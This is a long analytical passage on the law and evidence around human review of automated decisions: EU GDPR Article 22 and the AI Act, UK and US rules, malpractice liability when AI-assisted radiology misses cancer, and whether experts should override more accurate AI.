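Suppose a hospital's software scores patients as they arrive in the emergency department. If a nurse examines each patient and uses the score as advice, the nurse decides who goes first. If the software orders the queue and nobody looks at a patient until their turn, the decision is automated, and its effect is probably significant because patients can die waiting.

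The hospital has fewer exceptions than the bank because it uses health data. Under Article 22, a contract is not enough for decisions based on such data, so the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent. If nurses see every patient but almost never depart from the score, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the queue may still count as automated, though the Court was not ruling on hospitals.

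In the German breast screening study, the conference recalled only about a third of the women flagged, so the score of 10 clearly did not decide who was recalled. Article 22 is a bigger obstacle to letting software clear mammograms that no radiologist reads. A court could see sending a woman home for two years as a significant decision, so a country that wanted to let software do this would be wise to authorise it by law.

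### What the AI Act demands of the overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies design AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and emergency patient triage. AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, such as screening software, also counts as high-risk. The Act does not cover military systems like Maven.

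Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
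- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The power to disregard the output is the most useful item for referral, because without it a reviewer can't decide anything. The evidence for the other items is mixed. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment never reported that the AI had got worse, so a hospital shouldn't depend on individual reviewers to notice malfunctions. Awareness of automation bias also offers only modest protection, since errors planted in a language model's output misled even physicians trained in AI.

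Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred, but if the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure could stay close to one in ten. A large exception lets EU or national law waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, and those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

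Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals and banks. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. If they use a high-risk system for decisions about credit, benefits or similar matters, they must tell the people affected.

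The Act leaves two gaps that matter for referral. It sets no limit on caseload, so a caseworker with 200 files a day would have to argue that "support" includes enough time. It also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs only for a suitable period of at least six months. A missed cancer may take two years to be discovered, and by then a screening programme that kept logs for the minimum period could no longer reconstruct what the radiologist saw.

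### When these duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | Breast screening software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

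An emergency triage program that is also a medical device belongs to both types, so a careful hospital would prepare for the earlier date.

Many systems will have longer to comply, because a company that sold a particular model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Vendors such as Vara update screening software often, so when the duties apply to that software will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

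Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. The regulation sets this deadline in a paragraph about systems already on the market, although the law firm Cooley describes it as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. An agency that buys a newly launched benefits system in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030 to comply.

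The amendment also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for regulated products where other product laws give equal or better protection. It does not let the Commission limit Article 26, so hospitals will still have to choose and support competent reviewers. But the EU has weakened the separate duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must now help staff learn, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

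### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

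Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender may refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human and contest it. It therefore has less reason than a German lender to employ a reviewer for show, although it could still avoid having to provide these safeguards if its reviewer passed the test.

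A significant decision based on health data can be solely automated only with either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. This could affect clinics that let DERM, the skin lesion program, remove patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a second read. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, treats effects on access to medical care as potentially significant.

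The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets five criteria for the reviewer. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The reviewer has to do this for every decision, because with spot checks nobody sees the unchecked cases. The people who designed the system don't count as reviewers. The ICO also expects a record of how the reviewer was involved.

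The five criteria require more than a signature, but a reviewer could meet them all and still repeat the computer's mistake. A Michigan official who carefully checked the averaged wages could have done so, because that official would have considered the data on which the accusation was based. The Dutch requirement to look beyond the algorithm's inputs is better on this point.

The British guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. The ICO consulted on it in the spring and still called it "forthcoming" in its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO's draft impact assessment mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

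### American laws on insurance denials

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states now regulate how health insurers use software to refuse care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is among the most detailed. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so Cigna's PxDx would not be exempt just because it does simple sorting.

Under the California law, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so a doctor who reviewed only billing codes would break this rule regardless of how long the review took.

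The law also limits the software that advises her. The software must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and can't rely solely on data about other patients. It must not discriminate or replace the professional's judgment. Insurers must review its performance periodically and let the state inspect the software. These rules apply whether the insurer reviews a claim before, during or after treatment.

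The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't prohibit productivity targets. Its reach is also limited because federal law largely prevents states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans and Medicare Advantage. Medicare's own rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review a medical denial, and require the plan to consider the individual patient. UnitedHealth's arrangement, as the company describes it, fits those rules well. The pressure STAT reported was on the care coordinators, who did not make the final denials.

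Other states word their laws differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". The Texas wording sounds strictest, but it is unclear whether a system has partly made the decision when a doctor reads its recommendation and agrees.

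### Software that a clinician can check

American law can exempt software from medical device regulation if a human can review its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's notes, and it must advise a health professional instead of the patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

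Breast screening software analyses images, so it counts as a device no matter how carefully radiologists check it. A program like Penda Health's AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes, might qualify for the US exemption if it showed the basis for its advice.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains what independent review requires. The developer should describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. Software for urgent decisions usually remains a device, because the clinician may not have time to review its reasoning. An emergency triage score would probably remain a device for this reason. The FDA also relaxed its 2022 position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if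 only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The FDA considers whether a clinician *could* check the advice, whereas the ICO looks at what the reviewer does in each case. The FDA doesn't assess exempt software before doctors use it, so the clinician's check takes the place of the agency's. If a language model's diagnoses take as much work to check as Sánchez suggests, a busy doctor may have everything she needs to review them and still not do it.

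### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws of this kind depend on a mistaken assumption that people can do the overseeing. He examined 41 policies, all of which depend on it. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff be able to override the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't provide this oversight. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and don't reliably do better when given explanations of the software's advice.

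He thinks such policies can do harm because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can use the system, while front-line staff take the blame when it fails, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the worry. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing although the company behind it kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would not determine the sentence, since the judge still had discretion.

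Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If tests showed that staff could not catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not cite their oversight as a reason to adopt it.

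In Michigan, almost half of the reviewed fraud decisions that involved staff were wrong, so a trial on 50 past cases would probably have revealed more than 20 false accusations before the system was used on anyone.

But Green's claim about human ability is too broad. The Allegheny call workers and the German radiologists caught errors, and both groups had their own information and could act on it. His argument is strongest against laws that require a reviewer without ensuring these conditions.

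The best reply to him is that approving a system in advance, even by public vote, can't correct an individual mistake. Even if an agency proves that its system is right 98% of the time, a woman wrongly accused in the other 2% still needs an official to check her pay records and withdraw the accusation. Human review also gives people someone to question, which matters even when the decision is right.

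This reply defends human review but not the assumption that it works, and Green would allow reviewers if an agency had shown that they were effective. The remaining dispute is over who must prove that review works. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, also finds that the European laws neglect the quality of oversight. The AI Act will require public bodies to describe their oversight measures before they first use most stand-alone high-risk systems, but a description doesn't show whether the measures work. The Act, the ICO's draft and California's law do not expressly require a deployer to measure what share of the software's errors its reviewers catch. Legislators could add that requirement without abandoning human review, and a deployer could meet it by planting test cases with known answers.

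## Who is held responsible when a reviewed decision is wrong?

A hospital could employ careful reviewers, test them with planted errors and still miss a woman's cancer. The laws on human review mostly won't entitle her to compensation, so she has to rely on older law about negligence and defective products. Her chances depend on what went wrong.

Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small tumour. The screening software marks the image normal, a radiologist agrees, and eighteen months later she finds a lump. She could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the software's developer, but she would have to prove something different against each.

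### Both miss the tumour

Most malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases in which the share was 71.3%, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged about $344,000.

To win against the radiologist, the patient must show that he fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done with the same image, and that his mistake harmed her. Many cases of missed tumours don't meet that test. A tumour is easy to see once someone knows where to look, so expert witnesses have to judge the old image as if they didn't know what happened next. If many competent radiologists would also have missed the tumour, he wasn't negligent. The software's all-clear doesn't excuse him, because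 his job was to read the image himself, but his lawyers can offer it as evidence that the tumour was hard to see.

Proving harm can be just as difficult. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treatment cut his estimated chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost by three judges to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Massachusetts and some other American states let patients claim for the lost chance itself.

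An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence. If the radiologist is a hospital employee, the patient can claim from the hospital without showing that anyone else was at fault. Many American radiologists are contractors, though, and a hospital may then argue that it isn't liable for their negligence.

The patient's claim against the developer is probably her weakest. A program that misses one cancer in ten, as its vendor said it would, is arguably working as designed. In the United States, she would usually need to identify a design flaw or an inadequate warning. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how a product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the AI caused the harm. He adds that the defendants may blame one another, and that their contracts may have shifted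 liability between them.

A developer can also argue that the doctor is responsible. The developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A human in the loop can therefore give a developer a legal defence, which may work even if the human catches no errors.

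### The radiologist overrides a correct flag

Now suppose the software had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed the mark. The patient has little claim against the developer, because the program was right. Her case against the radiologist looks stronger, because the software had drawn his attention to the spot.

Dismissing AI flags is a normal part of a radiologist's work. Most of the women flagged in the German screening study had no confirmed cancer, so a radiologist who never dismissed a flag would be doing the job badly. The patient should therefore have to show that a competent radiologist would not have dismissed this particular flag. If the radiologist wrote down at the time why the spot looked harmless, experts can assess that reason. Otherwise, he has to reconstruct his reasoning years later, when everyone knows he was wrong.

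She might also have a claim against the hospital for letting one radiologist dismiss a flag alone. Her lawyers could argue that the German unit's practice of sending every such case to a conference was safer. The hospital could reply that many good programmes work without a conference.

### The hospital sets the threshold too high

In this version, the hospital had raised the software's threshold to reduce false alarms. Her tumour scored just below the new threshold, so the software marked the image normal and the radiologist saw no flag.

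A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its doctors'. American courts have accepted this since at least *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). The patient would have to prove that a reasonable hospital would not have chosen this threshold. A missed cancer would not be enough to prove this, because every threshold misses some. Showing that the hospital departed from the vendor's recommendation would not be enough either. The British programme that Ciurescu and colleagues describe would have recalled nearly half of all women if it had kept the vendor's setting.

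She would need to know what the hospital tested, how many cancers it expected to miss and why it accepted that number. A hospital that chose carefully will have documents that show this. Those documents may also look terrible in court, since they record that a committee knowingly accepted some missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms. Some hospitals may be tempted to write less down, but then they can't show that they considered the tradeoff.

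The software's log can prove that the old threshold would have produced a flag, but not that the flag would have led to a diagnosis. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the alerts, so the hospital could argue that this radiologist would have rejected the patient's too. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

### An update makes the software worse

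Suppose instead that the software could find tumours like hers until the developer released a faulty update. The radiologist could not realistically have detected the fault from one image, and the heart-sound experiment suggests he might not have noticed it over many images either. He is negligent only if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour without help.

The patient's best evidence would come from an expert running her mammogram through both the earlier and later versions and comparing the results. For that, she needs the hospital's record of which version it used that day, and the developer must have kept the earlier one.

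The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this kind of claim easier. It covers software, including cloud software, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software sold before then generally stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

Under the directive, she must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

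The directive also deals with some of the problems Cohen describes. Once a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

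A mistake by the radiologist would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer could try to recover some of the money from him or the hospital afterwards. A contract can't take away her claim either. But the developer might argue that people can expect less from software sold to advise doctors than from software that works alone. Courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument.

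The hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using defective software, but it could be if it developed or substantially modified the program. It could also be liable for ordinary negligence. If the share of examinations flagged had halved the week after the update and nobody at the hospital looked into it, the patient would have a good argument that the hospital should have investigated.

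### Nobody reads the scan

If the software clears the mammogram by itself, the patient has no radiologist to sue, and a licence that leaves decisions to doctors no longer matches what happened. The patient would probably argue that the hospital was negligent in not having a doctor read the image.

Liability would depend heavily on how the developer intended the software to be used when selling it. If its instructions required a radiologist to read every image and the hospital dropped that step to save money, the hospital is in a weak position. If the developer sold the software for use without a radiologist, patients can expect more of the software, and a claim against the developer becomes more plausible.

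Suppose both followed the rules and the programme finds more cancers overall than before. It will still miss some tumours that a radiologist would have found, like the eight in the earlier estimate. The women with those tumours can prove more easily than most patients that a human reader would have changed the outcome. But they would struggle to prove negligence, because the hospital chose the arrangement that missed fewer cancers in total. Compensating them without requiring proof of negligence seems better. Sweden's patient insurance scheme already does this for many avoidable injuries.

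### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

In many American malpractice cases, a jury of laypeople decides whether the doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how laypeople react to AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of their group's story, then asked whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, siding with the patient.

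| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what he missed. In the brain bleed story, this raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the differences from using no AI were small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

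Error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed story, but in the cancer story the differences were about six and seven points, which is within the range of chance for groups of around 136 people. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that many people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who disagreed with it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

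Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false seems fair, because it shows them why a sensible radiologist dismisses some. The share of negative results that are wrong can mislead them, at least in screening, where cancer is rare. A program that cleared every woman in the German study would have found no cancers, yet less than 1% of its results would have been wrong. Jurors who hear a figure of 1% may conclude that the AI is excellent and the tumour must have been nearly invisible. The patient's lawyers would do better to ask what share of cancers the AI finds.

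The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge him. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. He had read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, first without it and then with it. Nearly 75% sided against him when he had read the scan once, compared with 53% when he had read it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the earlier experiment used the same hypothetical case.

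The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, while two readings suggest a deliberate professional judgment. This explanation fits poorly here because the radiologist rejected the machine's answer both times. Participants may have rewarded him for the extra effort.

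Participants read short written stories and answered a yes-or-no question, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Many claims also settle before a jury hears them. The follow-up leaves open whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). The direction of the main effect is believable because it appeared in both stories, but the exact percentages shouldn't be treated as anyone's odds in court.

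### The safest choice for the doctor

If real juries behave like this, a radiologist has a legal reason to accept flags he doesn't believe. Recalling a healthy woman causes her some worry and takes up a hospital appointment, but she is unlikely to sue. If he dismisses a correct flag, the patient could sue and use the AI's mark as her main evidence.

The German study gives an idea of the burden this kind of defensive agreement could create. If the conference had recalled everyone flagged, it would have called back 799 more women and found no additional known cancers. Assuming an hour of a radiologist's time per recall, as Hovda and colleagues did, this would have taken about 800 hours.

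Fear of lawsuits would make radiologists pay more attention only to places the AI has already marked, because participants didn't punish a radiologist more for going along with a wrong all-clear than for missing the same thing without AI. But experts seem to need the most encouragement to disagree when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, since Taib's experienced readers found far fewer of these cancers with the software than without it.

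Doctors and hospitals can also protect themselves by referring more cases. A radiologist might send a doubtful image to a colleague, or a hospital might lower its referral threshold so that doctors review more images. Some of those referrals will help patients. But if fear of being sued led a hospital to treat each missed disease as twice as bad, it would start referring patients at about half the previous probability of disease, as in the earlier cost example. The extra referrals would benefit patients somewhat, but not enough to justify them, because the added weight reflects the hospital's legal risk rather than harm to patients.

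The experiments measured jurors' attitudes, so they don't show that radiologists already behave defensively because of AI. Managers may still act on the results. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes the view that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, which workflow to require and whether to settle a case. A hospital that requires two readings because of these findings may also get better decisions, but it should check whether it does, since answering first didn't protect participants in the heart-sound experiment.

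### Does the blame fall on whoever could have prevented the error?

Legal scholars often argue that liability should fall on the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because liability gives that party a reason to prevent it. By that test, the radiologist should be liable for carelessly dismissing a correct flag, the hospital for a badly chosen threshold, and the developer for a faulty update. Professional bodies have proposed quite different rules.

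In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The Federation acknowledges that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions.

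This works well for the radiologist who dismisses a flag without a good reason, but badly for the faulty update, where it would make the radiologist a moral crumple zone. If nobody read the scan, it is unclear which physician it would apply to. A defender could say that patients need one person to turn to, and that doctors who expect the blame will refuse to use bad software. But a doctor can't refuse software his hospital requires. Ashoo, a physician, thinks the expectation made sense in 2024 but now doubts that doctors can meet it. He cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in a language model's medical information.

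The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, wants to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Its October 2026 framework gives each of them distinct duties. In the association's view, doctors shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Under such a clause, one party promises to cover another's losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a developer's mistake.

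In November the association went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm caused by products they require physicians to use.

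Dividing responsibility this way fits the faulty update and the badly chosen threshold much better than the medical boards' policy does. The case where both the software and the radiologist miss the tumour is harder. A good statute would have to say whether using the software "as intended" includes reading the image independently. If it does, a radiologist who barely looked gets no protection. If it only means following the instructions on the screen, the law would protect him even if he rubber-stamped the software's result.

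The question is more pressing because the AMA also wants physicians to have the final say. According to its announcement, the association adopted policies in June under which AI should assist and never decide by itself, with physicians overseeing its use. Physicians can consistently ask for that authority and refuse blame for defects they couldn't see, but they can't reasonably be excused for a judgment they were able to make. The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in drawing that line in their favor.

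Protecting doctors from liability could also leave patients without compensation. If the law protected the radiologist and the developer avoided liability, as in Alabama, the patient would be compensated only by proving that the hospital was negligent. Insurance for developers ensures that money is available, but the patient still has to win a case against a developer to receive it. A legislature that limits doctors' liability should make product claims easier at the same time, as the European directive does.

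Other groups also want someone else to take more responsibility. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. Developers and hospitals need each other to monitor the software properly. A developer can compare results across all its customers, which supports the hospitals' position, but only the hospital knows which of its own patients later turned out to have cancer.

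Agyei assigns duties across a system's whole life rather than holding one party responsible. She separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, so a hospital could fail in its duties without being legally liable. One of her cases is an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by predicting health needs from past costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. A doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed the error, but the developer could have found it by checking whether patients from different groups with the same score were equally ill.

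Agyei's approach fits errors like that one, along with the threshold, the update and the unread scan, because somebody could have prevented each before the patient arrived. It still needs a named person for each duty. Agyei also says that her framework is a proposal and that the law doesn't yet impose every duty in it. For now, a patient's lawyer could use it only to argue what a careful hospital would have done.

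## Should an expert keep the final say when the AI is more accurate?

In August 2026, four writers argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that giving physicians the final say over AI will soon be bad for patients.

### The case against a human veto

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla write that AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians at getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also write that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, letting a person correct it tends to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role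 in the age of AI*.

Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, a company that provides primary care online. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview by Southwick (2026), Emanuel also concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. He says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment discourages such tests. The cardiologist Eric Topol concluded that AI's superiority "remains unproven".

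Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees that AI often outperforms doctors when it is given a well-organized set of facts. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". This is a fair criticism of the study, although real patients can play down their symptoms too.

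Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made another. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The complaint about tidy facts doesn't apply here because the visits were real, but the study compared recommendations, not patients' outcomes. The physicians also may not have read the AI's advice, so the result doesn't establish that they considered it and wrongly rejected it.

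### When an override helps

An expert who corrects an AI's errors can still lower overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers. An expert reviewing them all reverses half of the AI's five errors, which gains 2.5 correct answers, and 5% of its 95 correct answers, which loses 4.75. Accuracy falls to 92.75% because, although she is ten times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, there are 19 times as many right answers.

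More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she reverses and *w* the share of its correct answers that she reverses. Accuracy after her review is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only if *w* is less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. In the example, that limit is 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.6%. It shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Most correct answers she can reverse if she catches half the errors | If she catches every error |
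|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Emanuel uses the figure of 99.9% for the AI's accuracy in his interview. At that level, even an expert who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she reversed more than one correct answer in 1,000.

The same condition can be put more simply: more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only about a third were. She doesn't need to be more accurate than the AI overall, but she does need to know when to step in. A hospital can check this by following up the cases in which its doctors overrode the software. (With more than two possible answers the test is harder to pass, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.)

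The calculation gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. In the earlier example on referral thresholds, a missed disease was weighted 100 and a false alarm 5. With those weights, overriding an all-clear is worthwhile if the doctor is right more than about 5% of the time, but dismissing a flag is worthwhile only if she is right more than about 95% of the time. This is another reason to require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a flag, though a hospital could let any doctor call a patient back without one. The German screening conference seems to have met even the 95% threshold, since none of the women whose flags it dismissed had a known cancer.

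An expert can also protect against a breakdown of the AI. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 50% and the expert kept reviewing its outputs in the same way, her review would raise accuracy to 72.5%, a gain of 22.5 points, compared with a loss of 2.25 points in normal times. But the AI would have to be broken for about one case in eleven before the gains offset the losses, and a hospital that monitors its software should notice a fault long before then.

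### What the experiments found

The arithmetic shows that experts could do harm, but not how often they do. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

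Three tasks from one set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI. Two of them show the split clearly:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little idea which of the AI's answers to reject. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

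This supports Emanuel and his co-authors on average, but results varied too much between experiments to treat it as a general law. Many participants were students or online workers, and the search ended in June 2023, so it missed most research on language models. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. The pooled result is therefore evidence against giving a weaker judge a veto over every case, but is much less informative about referring only selected cases.

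Newer results with language models are mostly similar. On six written diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, physicians who could consult it 76%, and physicians with ordinary reference tools 74%. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the scores were 42%, 41% and 34%, respectively. The physicians with GPT-4 could consult it as a chatbot but weren't given a finished answer to accept or reject, so their lower scores may be due to how they used it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, likewise describes AI outperforming people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but cautions that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

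### A model in the emergency department

The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians come from earlier studies that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used as baselines in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. Their own main test used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each read the same text from the record and listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close:

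| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

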